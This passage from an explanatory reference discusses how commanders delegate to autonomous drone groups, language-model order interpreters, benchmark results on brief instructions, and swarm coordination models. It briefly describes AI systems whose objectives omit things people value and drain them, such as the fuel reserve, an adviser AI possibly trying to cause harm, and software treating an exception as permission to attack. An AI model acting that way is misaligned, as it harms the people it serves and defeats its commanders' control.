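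Engineers could estimate that value by running the same software in many simulated pursuits and comparing its choices with those of experienced officers. The estimate would be only as good as the simulations, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create situations the simulations don't cover.

### More than one dimension

Real orders govern many things at once, including distance, height, fuel and the number of aircraft that leave the search, and this can make freedom safer. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) shows that a superior can link several decisions so that the bias in one offsets the bias in another. Suppose Group 2 is following two boats and would go too far after each. The commander could fix the total distance at 20 kilometres and let the group divide it. The bias pushes both distances up equally, so it does not affect how the group divides the total.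 The average loss is 1/24 per boat, half that of two fixed orders, however large the bias. Linking the decisions therefore makes some freedom worthwhile even when *b* is above 0.5 and separate ceilings would be useless.

Extra dimensions also create a danger that a single number *b* does not capture. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) examines systems whose objective includes only some of the things people value. If such a system keeps improving its score until it settles, the omitted things end up at their minimum. The error is then much larger than a steady 2 kilometres. If the objective rewards tracking and leaves out the fuel reserve, the aircraft will tend to run the reserve down as far as they can. If the commander sets a minimum reserve, the aircraft are likely to return with exactly that amount, so the minimum should be one the commander would accept on every flight.

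Herrmann and colleagues distinguish trusting a system with every decision from trusting it with a particular kind. They prove that the first requires almost perfect agreement about values and complete trust in the system's beliefs, while the second can make sense despite considerable disagreement. They also point out that a more capable system encounters different problems. An aircraft that can fly farther out to sea may come across a neighbouring state's patrol boat, and its good record inside the sector is weak evidence of how it will behave outside it.

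### Rare and extreme errors

The model's average is also based on a bias that is the same every time, but software can work well for months and then fail badly. Suppose Group 2 chooses the right distance in 999 pursuits out of 1,000 and flies 200 kilometres too far in the other. That error is 10 on the model's scale, which gives a penalty of 100. The average penalty over all the pursuits is then 0.1, which is worse than the result of the crude order to fly 10 kilometres every time.

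A ceiling of 18 kilometres would reduce the average cost to less than 0.001, as long as the limit still worked when the software failed. Against a steady bias of 0.1, the same ceiling reduced it by only 13%. For machines, then, the best argument for ceilings is probably that they protect against failures nobody has seen in testing.

The commander can also limit how much of the force one bad decision affects. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a doctor who takes advice from an AI system that may be trying to cause harm. If only a quarter of patients need a treatment, and the doctor gives the system only information that singles out 1% of them, then bad advice can lead to the wrong treatment of at most that 1%. Letting the system influence more patients raises both the possible benefit and the possible harm. In the strait, the commander can set a similar limit without estimating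 *b*. If the order lets only two of the six aircraft leave the sector, even the worst pursuit takes away at most a third of the search.

### Setting a limit and prescribing a method

Ceilings and step-by-step instructions both restrict a subunit, but a commander must know the right action in advance to write good instructions. Setting a good ceiling only requires knowing what would be too much. The battalion commander in the Marine Corps story could not see the thorn bushes, so he could not choose the platoon's route well. He could still have told the lieutenant which road not to cross and when to arrive.

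A limit also interferes less often than an exact instruction. The ceiling of 18 kilometres changes what Group 2 does in one pursuit out of five, while an instruction to fly exactly 10 kilometres changes what it does in nearly all of them. Limits are easier to check as well, because a flight log shows whether an aircraft went beyond 18 kilometres but not whether 12 kilometres was the right distance for a particular boat.

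Sometimes a short list of options works better than a ceiling. Jia gives an example that fits the strait if boats leaving the sector are equally likely to stop at an anchorage 8 kilometres out or continue to a channel at 18 kilometres. With its usual bias, the group would fly 10 or 20 kilometres. If the order permits only 8 and 18, the group picks the right distance both times. The best ceiling, 18 kilometres, still lets it fly 2 kilometres too far after every boat that stops at the anchorage. The list works because the commander knows the two places where boats go. If a boat stopped halfway between them, the list would force an error of 5 kilometres.

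For pursuits out to sea, the commander might write to Group 2:

> If a boat that could reach the shipping lane leaves your sector to seaward, follow it as far as you judge useful, up to 18 kilometres. Send no more than two aircraft at a time. Turn back in time to land with a quarter of your fuel.

Each limit guards against a different mistake. The distance limit stops a runaway pursuit, the limit on aircraft protects the search, and the fuel limit covers something that the software's objective may have left out. Armies call limits like these control measures. The group still chooses which boats to follow, its route and height, and when to give up. (The calculation considers one group at a time, so it leaves out the trouble that two groups with generous orders could cause each other.)

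This order is several times longer than "Follow the first boat for 10 kilometres", yet it permits far more. Exceptions and extra options enlarge what an order permits, while new restrictions can only shrink it.

Even the size of the set of permitted actions is only a rough guide to its value. In the example with the anchorage, two permitted distances worked better than a continuous range. Options that a group would never pick add nothing, which is why a floor at *b* made no difference to a group with perfect sensors. Similarly, permission to fly 18 kilometres doesn't help if the software always turns the group back at the edge of the sector. To predict the effect of an order, the commander needs to know which of the permitted actions the group would choose.

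## How machines turn an order into actions

Before a group of aircraft can act on an order, software has to convert it into headings, speeds and camera angles. The commander makes some of these choices in the order, and the software determines the rest. Like two lieutenants given the same order, two groups with different software may therefore behave quite differently.

Suppose the commander in the strait tells Group 2 over the radio, "Watch the boats coming out of the north harbour, and tell me if any of them turns for the lane." A human pilot would understand this at once, but a machine works through several stages and can go wrong at any of them.

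### From speech to flight

The first stage turns sound into text. Even a small mistake can matter, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound much alike over engine noise. Processing speech also takes time. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) describes a system that lets people direct simulated robots by voice or text. The faster of the two speech models tested needed about four seconds per command. A boat doing 30 knots covers about 60 metres in that time. The delay hardly matters for tracking, but it may be too long for a group under attack.

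Next, the software has to connect the words to things in the world, which researchers call grounding. "The boats" could mean the ones now at the harbour mouth or every boat that leaves before 08:00. "Watch" could mean circling overhead or keeping out of sight. The commander probably had one meaning in mind for each but didn't think to say it.

The software then makes a plan and divides it into tasks for individual aircraft. The plan might be to keep two aircraft over the harbour mouth and send one to follow each boat that leaves. In CommandSwarm, a language model writes the plan as a behaviour tree, a branching set of conditions and actions ("if a target is in view, approach it; otherwise keep searching"). The model chooses these conditions and actions from a fixed list.

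Before anything moves, the software should check the plan against its limits. In CommandSwarm, a classifier screens out unsafe or irrelevant commands before the language model receives them. A parser (a simple program that reads the tree) then rejects any plan that is malformed or contains an action missing from the list. The language model cannot run a plan itself. Majeed and Majid adapted a small model to write these plans, using 2,063 synthetic examples, and tested it on 50 new commands. With no sample trees in the prompt, the parser accepted 72% of the adapted model's plans and none of the original model's. With two samples, it accepted 98% of the adapted model's plans and 94% of the original's.

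A parser can confirm that each action is on the list, but not that the plan does what the commander meant. A tree that sends Group 2 to the south harbour would pass even if the commander meant a different harbour. Majeed and Majid also scored how closely each tree resembled a reference tree, and they acknowledge that neither score shows that a plan is right. They didn't measure how many dangerous commands the classifier catches.

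Conditions often change during a mission, as when boats turn or batteries run down. Many systems translate the order once, before take-off, and then follow the result. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a language model involved throughout. The model issues a basic command such as "take off" or "go to this point", receives the aircraft's position and status, and chooses the next command. Each aircraft's interface also runs simple checks, such as refusing a take-off command without a positive height. This arrangement can adapt to unforeseen events, but if the model runs on a distant computer, a group that loses its link to that computer receives no further commands from the model.

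The last stage is the report back, which is most useful if it starts before the mission does. Software could restate the order, as Sherman restated Grant's: "Group 2 will follow every boat that leaves the north harbour before 08:00, at a distance of two kilometres, and report any that turns west." The commander would notice if "watch" had become "follow". But a restatement shows only how the software interpreted the words, and the part that flies the aircraft may still act on something other than that interpretation.

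### Order forms, plays and plain speech

Armed forces have tried to remove ambiguity by restricting the language. The U.S. Army began work around 2000 on Battle Management Language, a fixed vocabulary and grammar for orders, so that officers could command simulated units in exercises without an operator retyping everything. Its successor, C2SIM, became an international standard in 2020 and also covers robots. In a grammar that Ulrich Schade and Michael Hieb proposed for the older language, an order has set places for the task, the giver, the receiver, the object, the location, the times and the purpose. An order to Group 2 might look roughly like this:

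> observe / headquarters / Group 2 / all boats / north harbour / start 06:00 / end 08:00 / in order to secure the shipping lane

Machines from different makers should interpret an order written in a formal language the same way, and a program can spot a missing end time. But the format works best for fairly detailed orders. It can include the purpose of a mission order, but a machine needs additional software to use that purpose when the plan fails.

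In 2007, Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a different kind of interface, called a delegation interface. The commander calls a play by name, much as Soviet headquarters did with rehearsed operations, and the software stores the tasks in each play. The commander can accept the default settings or specify any part of the play, such as the route, the number of aircraft or an action to avoid, and a planning program works out the rest. The same play can therefore serve as a detailed order or a broad one, depending on how much the commander specifies. Engineers can test each play thoroughly beforehand, but they can't write one for every situation, and a commander in a hurry may forget the default settings.

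Language models accept almost any sentence, so they are the easiest of these interfaces to use and the hardest to check. If an order lacks an end time, a formal system can send it back, but a language model may fill in a time itself.

| | Order language | Menu of plays | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the commander provides | A completed form | The name of a play, plus any changes | A sentence |
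| If a detail is missing | The software can reject the order | The usual setting applies | The model may fill it in |
| If the task is new | The vocabulary may not cover it | There may be no play for it | The model usually produces a plan, good or bad |
| A mistake that is easy to miss | A correct form for the wrong task | A forgotten setting | A plausible misreading |

Designers can combine these interfaces. CommandSwarm accepts free-form speech but allows only the actions on its list, which are simple ones such as approaching a target or forming a line. If the list contained tested plays instead, a misheard order might still produce the wrong play, but engineers would have tested that play too. The commander could also confirm a name like "harbour watch" much faster than a page of instructions. For a force that must be ready soon, having language models choose from tested plays is probably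 safer than letting them compose every movement.

### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

The U.S. military wants software that can take plain-language orders for whole fleets. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, launched a prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They want companies to build an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, which would turn a person's order into tasks for a mixed group of machines. According to DIU (2026), awards could total $100 million, and companies must complete each short test round to reach the next.

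Earlier Navy swarm events were much simpler than the Pentagon's $100M challenge, in which machines from different makers can make some decisions themselves. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* mentions one earlier event in which about a dozen boats performed basic manoeuvres and another with choreographed movements.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Warfare Group at the launch, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". An order written that way would be a good objective order. The sample commands that DIU gave companies are narrower. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes two. One is a detailed order that puts five craft into a named formation. The other tells the machines to hold position, save their batteries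 and await further tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

The second command leaves the software to decide what counts as a threat and what to do once one crosses the line. A human crew would know what to do from its briefing and standing rules. Without those, an orchestrator could report the crossing, retreat, follow the intruder or treat the exception as permission to attack, and each response would fit the command. Reporting and asking for instructions is the most cautious choice, but it only helps if the link works.

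DIU's guidance requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent connections, and perhaps eventually with no connection to outside computers. Breaking Defense reports that the software must also give operators a realistic picture of what the communications allow and what the machines are doing, "preventing false assumptions of control". For instance, if the commander changes Group 2's order while the group is out of contact, the screen should show that the aircraft are still following the old one.

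Companies and officials have also tried to limit the role of language models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined two of the selected companies. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder reports that several defence officials also wanted to limit generative AI to translation.

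Restricting a model to translation is sensible, but translation can involve much discretion. If the commander says "watch the boats" and the model passes on the numbers of three particular boats, the model has chosen the targets of the search. If it instead fills in a form and leaves unclear fields blank, the choice stays with the commander. The restriction therefore needs to specify what the model may add.

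A person can also choose the targets and delegate the rest. In Swarm Forge, a Pentagon experiment on 8 January, a leader drone and three expendable followers struck three simulated tanks within seconds. The company that supplied the software told Breaking Defense that one operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

The Pentagon has not yet published the results of the Orchestrator challenge, which it originally planned to run as a rapid series of rounds over about six months. According to a 19 November announcement reported by Newsroom America, results will be released only when the challenge is complete. For now, the best public evidence about how machines handle brief orders comes from academic experiments, most of them in simulators.

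### The shoe-cleaning experiment

The most careful of these experiments, *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used 20 household chores in a simulated home, with instructions for each written at several levels of detail. The finest instructions usually cover a single action, such as soaking the rag, while the coarsest may be as broad as "clean the shoes". A program monitored the simulation and issued whichever instruction applied at each moment, so the software being tested never had to remember a long order.

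To compare tasks as different as opening a package and cleaning a kitchen, Huang and colleagues needed a measure of how much an instruction leaves to the machine. They used width, the largest number of facts that the machine has to keep track of at any one time if it follows the best plan. Cleaning two shoes with a wet rag shows how it works:

| Step | Facts to keep track of | Width |
|---|---|---|
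| Walk to the rag | Distance to the rag | 1 |
| Carry the rag to the sink | Rag in hand, distance to the sink | 2 |
| Soak the rag | Rag in hand, at the sink, tap on | 3 |
| Clean the first shoe | Rag in hand, rag wet, distance to the shoe | 3 |
| Clean the second shoe | The same, plus first shoe already clean | 4 |

An instruction that covers several steps has the width of its most demanding step. Cleaning *k* shoes has a width of *k* + 2, because the machine must remember every shoe it has finished, so "clean both shoes" has a width of 4. "Walk to the rag" has a width of 1. By the same logic, "follow boat 7" is narrow, while "keep track of every boat that could reach the lane" gets wider with each boat that appears.

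Huang and colleagues compared width with the number of words, objects and action verbs in an instruction. Only width was consistently related to success, which fell as width rose, but the relationship was weak. On the tasks with the fewest instructions, the correlation was −0.26, so width accounted for only about 7% of the variation in success. The finest instructions averaged 41 words and some of the coarsest 42, which fits the earlier evidence that the length of an order is a poor guide to the freedom it leaves.

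Huang and colleagues then trained separate policies, the software that turns camera images and words into movements, on fine, medium and coarse instructions. They tested each policy on the kind of instruction it had been trained on. The success rate was high for fine instructions, lowest for medium ones and in between for coarse ones. The coarse result is surprising because coarse instructions leave the most planning to the machine.

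This is probably because the policies trained on coarse instructions relied mainly on the pictures. Training does little to teach a policy what the words mean if it can guess the instruction from the picture. "Clean the shoes" is easy to guess from a picture of a room with dirty shoes and a rag, but the picture doesn't show whether the next step is to turn on the tap or pick up the rag. When Huang and colleagues trained a separate model to guess the instruction from the picture, its error was 40% lower for coarse instructions than for fine ones.

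They tested this by removing some or all of the instructions. Policies trained on coarse instructions succeeded 15.6% of the time with only a statement of the goal and 12.8% with no language at all, so the goal statement made almost no difference. These policies still made some use of language, since removing their full instructions lowered their success rate by 20 percentage points, compared with 36.3 points for policies trained on fine instructions. Evidence from inside the models was mixed, with two of the three designs seeming to attend more to images when the instructions were coarse and the third showing no clear pattern.

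The danger for a commander is that a machine can succeed on a broad order without understanding it. If every exercise in the strait has boats heading for the shipping lane and an order to track them, aircraft that always chase such boats will pass every time. They would still chase the boats if the commander ordered them to ignore them and watch the harbour. Engineers can detect this by changing the order while keeping the scene the same. If the group behaves the same way under two orders that require different actions, it isn't following either order.

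Varied training seems to help. Policies trained mostly on fine instructions, with some medium and coarse ones mixed in, relied more on language and succeeded 34.3% of the time on instructions of width 3, compared with 1.0% for policies trained only on fine instructions and 22.9% for those trained only on coarse ones. Software that a force trains only on detailed orders may therefore fail when an officer gives a brief one. Even the best mixture failed completely on the widest instructions.

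### Short orders to a drone

Brief orders caused similar trouble for a simulated drone. In *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a drone whose software was trained on long, exact directions. A typical one gave a turn, a distance of 30 metres and the colour, shape and roof of the destination. They asked 16 people to write natural instructions for 203 of the same flights, such as "Fly toward the building ahead." The routes, starting points and software stayed the same. A flight counted as a success if the drone finished within 20 metres of the goal.

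The drone succeeded on 63 flights with the detailed directions (31.03%) and on 23 with the short ones (11.33%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The drone's average final distance from the goal was slightly smaller with the short directions, 109 metres compared with 117, so the detailed directions produced more successes but did not bring the failed flights closer to the goal.

Chen and colleagues then put a translator between the person and the drone, without changing the flight software. The translator is a small model that receives the short order and camera images and writes a fuller instruction. They trained it on flights that had succeeded with detailed directions but failed with shortened ones. For each flight, it proposed three versions of the instruction, the drone flew them all in the simulator, and the translator learned to prefer the versions that worked best.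 It trained on orders that another language model had shortened, and when it later received the human ones, success rose to 32.51%, or 66 flights. (A remark in the paper's discussion that nobody had measured the translator on human orders contradicts this result, which appears in both the abstract and the main results.)

The drone could evidently fly many of these routes already and needed only an order in terms it could use. On the artificially shortened orders, a translator trained on the results of flights reached 37.93%, better than the original directions, while one that only imitated those directions reached 29.55%.

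The translator in this study did not operate the controls, but it nearly tripled the success rate on human orders by adding details the person hadn't given. In the strait, those details might include which boat to follow and how close to fly. The commander should at least be able to see them before take-off, since they have become part of the order. The translator wrote its instruction once, at the start, and could not revise it when the situation changed.

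Translating orders could not make up for a navigation system that flew poorly. In environments where two other navigation systems had trained, translation raised success on shortened orders from 6.11% to 10.00% with one system and from 0.83% to 7.50% with the other. In environments new to the weakest system, its success rate was zero with every method.

The drone in Chen and colleagues' test had never been trained on short orders, so it struggled partly because the wording was unfamiliar. In *HUGE-Bench*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on each kind of order, short and detailed. Their eight drone tasks, set in simulated copies of four real places, include inspecting a road, mapping an area and circling a building. A short order such as "Inspect the building on the left" leaves the drone to work out the steps that a detailed order would list, which are to find the correct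 building, approach it, descend, circle it at a safe distance and return to the start.

All four models did worse with short orders. The best one passed near the points on the reference route about 70% of the time with detailed orders and 58% with short ones. Another dropped from 48% to 29%. The missing steps seem to cause difficulty even when the software has been trained on many short orders. These scores aren't comparable with Chen and colleagues' success rates, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap in their results came from unfamiliar wording and how much from missing steps.

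Some of the failures would worry a commander more than a crash. In the examples Guo and colleagues show, a drone sometimes flew well but circled the wrong building. On longer tasks it lost track of its progress, stopped early or repeated what it had already done. If Group 2 did the same, the screen might show it steadily and competently tracking the wrong boat.

Low collision rates can mislead too. With short orders, the weakest model had the lowest collision rate on the obstacle course, 0.3%, but it covered only 11% of the reference route across the tasks. Guo and colleagues warn that safety figures mean little when a drone performs so badly it may just be spinning in place. The best model's collision rate doubled with short orders, from 0.9% to 1.8%.

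### Several machines and stronger models

These experiments mostly used small models and one machine at a time. Iannoli and colleagues tested six larger models, including GPT 5.2, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with several simulated drones. The missions included covering an area, holding a formation and working with ground sensors to irrigate a field. A person stated the mission in ordinary language, and the model directed the drones without human help.

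Even on simple missions, the models were not reliable when they had to work everything out alone. They did much better with planning tools made for the task and with automatic prompts triggered when a model tried an invalid sequence or stopped before completing the mission. In the area mission, for example, a known positioning algorithm usually improved the result, although not for every model. Longer reasoning did not reliably make a model more successful. Stronger models have appeared since, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

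The planning tools helped because dividing an area among aircraft is a geometry problem that ordinary software solves well. A language model is more useful for working out which area the commander means. This supports the division of labour in CommandSwarm, where the model interprets the order and conventional software controls what may run. It also suggests that better language models will still need tested plays and checks, though perhaps fewer.

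Field tests are rarer, but *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes one with a drone and a ground robot. A language model planned the missions using maps that the robots built as they travelled and shared when they had contact. The pair worked on seven missions stated in plain language, outdoors in places they had no map of, over distances of up to about a kilometre. The test shows that robots can turn a plain-language order into movement outside a simulator, even with intermittent links, but not how often they succeed or whether more detailed orders would have produced better results.

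### From the simulator to the strait

The success rates in these studies are weak evidence of how a military force would perform. A simulated living room has no waves, glare or salt on the lens. Guo and colleagues' scenes contain no moving obstacles, while everything of interest in the strait moves. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey with co-authors at China's Academy of Military Sciences, lists directing swarms by language and running the models on board as open problems. According to the survey, most methods also choose from a few fixed moves, such as "forward" or "left", while real aircraft move continuously.

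The size of the models is a less serious objection than it seems, because a group that has lost its link has to rely on whatever models its aircraft can carry, while officers at a headquarters can use the most powerful ones available. Under DIU's requirements, the orchestrator may also eventually have to run without outside computers. A force could therefore have an excellent interpreter while connected and a mediocre one when cut off, which is when it most needs to interpret a broad order well.

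Soldiers also speak differently from the 16 people who wrote drone instructions. Military orders use standard terms, and officers have learned what those terms imply, so a short order between them may be less vague than it sounds. This helps the software only if its training covers the same terms and what officers understand by them. An armed force could repeat Chen and colleagues' experiment with its own officers and machines at little cost, and would learn much more from that than from the published percentages.

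The broader pattern is more likely to hold. Machines of quite different designs did worse when orders became shorter or less familiar, and better when they had trained on varied instructions or could rely on a tested planner. This doesn't mean that commanders should always give detailed orders, because the experiments did not account for such orders going out of date. Directions that suit the simulator may be wrong by the time a boat turns.

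They also had no enemy, which probably matters most for the policies that guess an order from the scene, because an enemy can change what the cameras see more easily than it can change the commander's words. If aircraft have learned to chase any fast boat heading for the lane, three cheap motorboats could draw them away from the harbour they were ordered to watch. Engineers can check for this weakness by sending out such boats in an exercise and seeing whether Group 2 stays where its order requires.

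## How subunits coordinate when the order leaves it to them

When an order leaves a decision to several groups, they must also make sure their choices are compatible. For instance, the mission order in the strait does not stop two groups from chasing the same boat.

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014) that cooperating machines could bring more mass, coordination and speed to the battlefield. In a related article, *Commanding the Swarm* (2015), he described four ways for such machines to coordinate: central control, hierarchy, consensus and emergent coordination.

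### Four arrangements

Under central control, every aircraft reports to one planner, which gives each of them a task. The planner has information from the whole force, so it avoids duplication and finds a workable plan quickly. It also needs the most bandwidth, because every report and instruction passes through it. An enemy who destroys or jams the planner can stop the whole force. *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a remedy in which another machine takes over, such as the one with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest. This works only if the successor has the necessary software. If the network splits in two, each half may appoint its own planner.

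Central control suits detailed orders, since the planner in effect writes one for each aircraft. But the commander can still give the planner a mission order, which leaves the force as a whole a lot of freedom even though each aircraft has almost none.

In a hierarchy, each group has a leader that takes instructions from above and directs the other five aircraft. Losing a leader disables one group rather than the force, and a group that loses its link to headquarters can keep working under its leader. UNIDIR reports that hierarchies work particularly well in small groups, because instructions take longer to pass down as the numbers grow. An objective order fits this arrangement best, because the leader can turn the objectives for its sector into tasks for its own aircraft. Leaders still have to coordinate with the neighbouring sector through headquarters, unless they can communicate directly.

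In consensus, the machines exchange proposals and choose one by vote or auction. When a new boat appears, each group might bid the extra minutes of flying that a pursuit would take, and the lowest bid wins. The messages are short enough for a weak link. If the network splits, however, each half will hold its own auction, and both may send aircraft after the same boat. The groups also have to calculate their bids the same way, because a group whose software underestimates its extra flying time will win more boats than it can follow. Consensus works with an objective or mission order to the whole force, as long as someone has decided what the bids should measure.

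Emergent coordination needs no messages. Each machine reacts to what it sees the others doing, as birds in a flock do, or to changes the others have made in their surroundings, as termites do when they build a mound. If every aircraft moved away from any friendly aircraft within five kilometres, 24 of them would tend to spread out over the strait without using a radio. Jammers cannot break this coordination directly, though fog might. Its main drawback is unpredictability. According to UNIDIR, engineers can know exactly how each machine works and still find it very hard to predict what the group will do.

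Scharre regards machines that react to their surroundings in line with a commander's intent as the ultimate form of decentralised execution. Emergent coordination therefore seems to suit mission orders, though even a very broad order relies on exact rules written into the machines' software before take-off. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point explains that swarms can organise themselves without radio if they combine cues from the environment with predetermined responses to particular situations. A commander who has lost contact cannot change those responses.

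Scharre and UNIDIR seem to disagree about which arrangement is fastest, but they are measuring different delays. Scharre expects central control and hierarchy to reach a good plan sooner, because a fully decentralised swarm may need many rounds of adjustment. UNIDIR rates decentralised arrangements as faster because a command goes straight to the whole swarm, with no planner to translate it for each machine. A decentralised force probably starts moving sooner but takes longer to divide the work well.

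UNIDIR concludes that no single arrangement is predictable, fast, resilient and easy to influence all at once. Its rankings are the researchers' judgments rather than measurements, but the conclusion is plausible. Forces can also mix arrangements. In the strait, the four leaders could bid among themselves for boats while each directed its own group centrally. Scharre thinks the best swarm would use a central planner while it had enough bandwidth and decide locally when it didn't.

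### How quickly four leaders can agree

The speed of consensus depends on who can talk to whom. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, set out the standard rule. Each machine holds a number, such as its estimate of when a boat will reach the shipping lane, and repeatedly moves it towards the numbers its neighbours hold:

*x*ᵢ(next) = *x*ᵢ + ε Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

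The sum runs over every neighbour *j* that machine *i* can hear, and the step size ε must be smaller than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours any machine has. If the links work in both directions and connect all the machines, directly or through others, their estimates converge to the average of their starting numbers. No machine has to collect all the estimates or know how many machines there are.

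Suppose the four group leaders estimate that a boat will reach the lane at 20, 24, 28 and 40 minutes past seven, and the step size is 1/4. If all four are linked to one another, each arrives at the average, 28, after one exchange. If they are linked in a line, so that each hears only the leaders next to it, their estimates after one exchange are 21, 24, 30 and 37. They need 15 exchanges before everyone is within a minute of 28.

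That example favours the fully linked network, because a step of 1/4 happens to suit it perfectly. The comparison is fairer if the leaders adjust continuously. How fast they agree then depends on the network's Laplacian, a square table with a row and a column for each machine. The diagonal gives each machine's number of neighbours, and the other entries are −1 for two linked machines and 0 for two unlinked ones. If λ₂ is its second-smallest eigenvalue, disagreement shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₂*t*).

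| How the four leaders are linked | Links | λ₂ | Speed compared with a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a line | 3 | 0.586 | 1 |
| One leader linked to the other three | 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| In a ring | 4 | 2 | 3.4 |
| All linked to one another | 6 | 4 | 6.8 |

Four leaders in a line therefore agree about seven times more slowly than four who are all linked to each other. Adding one link between the ends of the line, to form a ring, makes up a good part of the difference. The ring also stays connected if any one link is lost, whereas a line that loses its middle link splits into two pairs that cannot agree with each other.

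Where the links are placed matters even more in large networks. Olfati-Saber and colleagues give the example of 1,000 machines with ten links each. Connecting some of the machines to distant ones instead of near neighbours can raise λ₂ more than 1,500-fold, because information no longer has to pass slowly from neighbour to neighbour.

The rule works only if every machine follows it. If one leader never changes its number, the others gradually adopt that number, and if two such leaders disagree, the group never reaches agreement. A single faulty or captured aircraft could therefore impose its estimate on the other groups. Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* warns more generally that heavily interlinked drones can come to rely too much on the information they exchange. The leaders can also agree on a wrong estimate, as they would if all four mistook a ferry for a patrol boat.

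### How late the centre can be

A central planner can coordinate the groups' actions, but it works from reports that are already out of date. Each group sees its own current situation but may know nothing about its neighbours. The following model, an illustration made for this reference rather than a published result, compares central planning with decisions made by the groups themselves.

Groups 1 and 2 are searching side by side, and each can shift north or south of its planned position. The shifts that would best suit their own boats are θ₁ and θ₂, which are independent, average zero and have variance *v*. The shifts they actually make are *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the total loss is

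(*a*₁ − θ₁)² + (*a*₂ − θ₂)² + *k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)².

The first two terms measure how badly each group serves its own boats. The last term measures the damage done when the groups shift by different amounts, which lets boats slip between them. The larger *k* is, the more the groups' tasks depend on each other.

**Local initiative.** Each group knows its own need but not its neighbour's. If both move a fraction *f* of the way towards what their own boats require, the average loss is 2*v*[(1 − *f*)² + *kf*²]. The best fraction is 1/(1 + *k*), which gives a loss of 2*vk*/(1 + *k*). The more a group's task depends on a neighbour it cannot hear, the closer it should stay to the original plan. When *k* is 1, it should move only half as far as its own boats require, and when *k* is 4, only a fifth as far. This result quantifies the caution that Army doctrine asks of isolated subordinates.

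**Central direction.** The centre decides both shifts from a picture whose correlation with the truth is ρ. Its average loss is 2*v*[1 − ρ²(1 + *k*)/(1 + 2*k*)]. Central direction therefore beats local initiative when

ρ² > (1 + 2*k*)/(1 + *k*)².

The right-hand side is 0.75 when *k* is 1 and 0.36 when *k* is 4, so central direction is justified for closely connected tasks even when the centre's picture is fairly poor. When *k* is 0, the groups' tasks are unrelated and the centre can never do better than the groups.

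Delay makes the picture worse. If ρ falls as e^(−delay/*T*), then *T* describes how quickly the situation changes. With a *T* of 10 seconds, which might suit aircraft dodging interceptors, the centre can be at most 1.4 seconds late when *k* is 1 and 5.1 seconds late when *k* is 4. Both limits are proportional to *T*, so for slow boats with a *T* of 10 minutes they are 1.4 and 5.1 minutes, which is plenty of time for a central planner with a working link.

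**Sharing between peers.** If the groups tell each other their needs immediately, each can calculate the pair of shifts that a perfectly informed centre would have ordered, so the loss is the same, 2*vk*/(1 + 2*k*). The centre's only advantage in this model is that it has information about both groups, so peers who share that information don't need a superior to coordinate them.

Combining a late central plan with local knowledge also works well. The centre sends each group its shift along with the picture on which it based the plan. The group compares that picture with what it sees now and corrects its shift by 1/(1 + *k*) of the difference in its own need. The average loss is then

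2*vk*[ρ²/(1 + 2*k*) + (1 − ρ²)/(1 + *k*)].

The table compares the losses when *v* is 1, *T* is 10 seconds and the centre's information is 3 seconds old.

| How the groups choose their shifts | Loss when *k* = 1 | Loss when *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Each group decides alone | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| The centre decides, 3 seconds late | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| Each group corrects the centre's late plan | 0.82 | 1.21 |
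| Peers share everything immediately, or the centre is perfectly informed | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The corrected plan beats both local initiative and the uncorrected plan as long as the old picture has some value and the tasks depend on each other at all. A commander can make such corrections possible by adding one sentence to the order that gives the reason for it. For example, if the order "Shift two kilometres north" also includes "Most of the boats are off the north harbour", Group 2 can adjust when it sees that the boats have moved. Without that sentence, the group has no stated assumption to correct.

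The model favours the groups by assuming that they see their own needs perfectly and want exactly what the commander wants. This leaves out the errors of perception and bias that made freedom harmful in the pursuit example. But the model also makes coordination harder than it often is in practice, because real neighbours often face the same events. If a storm pushes all the boats south, both groups will tend to shift south without communicating.

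### Nelson's captains and the armies of 1914

*Power to the Edge* lists four conditions for self-synchronisation among peers:

- a clear and consistent understanding of the commander's intent
- good information and a shared awareness of the situation
- competence at every level of the force
- trust in the information, the equipment, and the people above, below and alongside

The senior commander's work still includes allocating resources and setting the rules of engagement. Alberts and Hayes don't recommend self-synchronisation where the conditions for it are missing.

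The main historical example is the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Fleets of the time usually fought in parallel lines, exchanging broadsides, which would have favoured the heavier French and Spanish ships. Horatio Nelson planned to sail straight at the enemy line and break it, so that the battle would become a series of fights between individual ships. This exposed the lightly armed bows of his ships during the approach, but his crews handled their ships better and fired faster and more accurately.

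Nelson discussed the plan with his captains in a series of meetings before the battle. Once the fighting began, they had little or no chance to communicate. Several times, a British ship saw another engaged with a larger opponent and attacked that opponent from the opposite side. The French and Spanish had few trained gunners, and crews under attack from both sides had to divide them. The combined fleet lost about 20 ships and the British none, though Nelson was killed.

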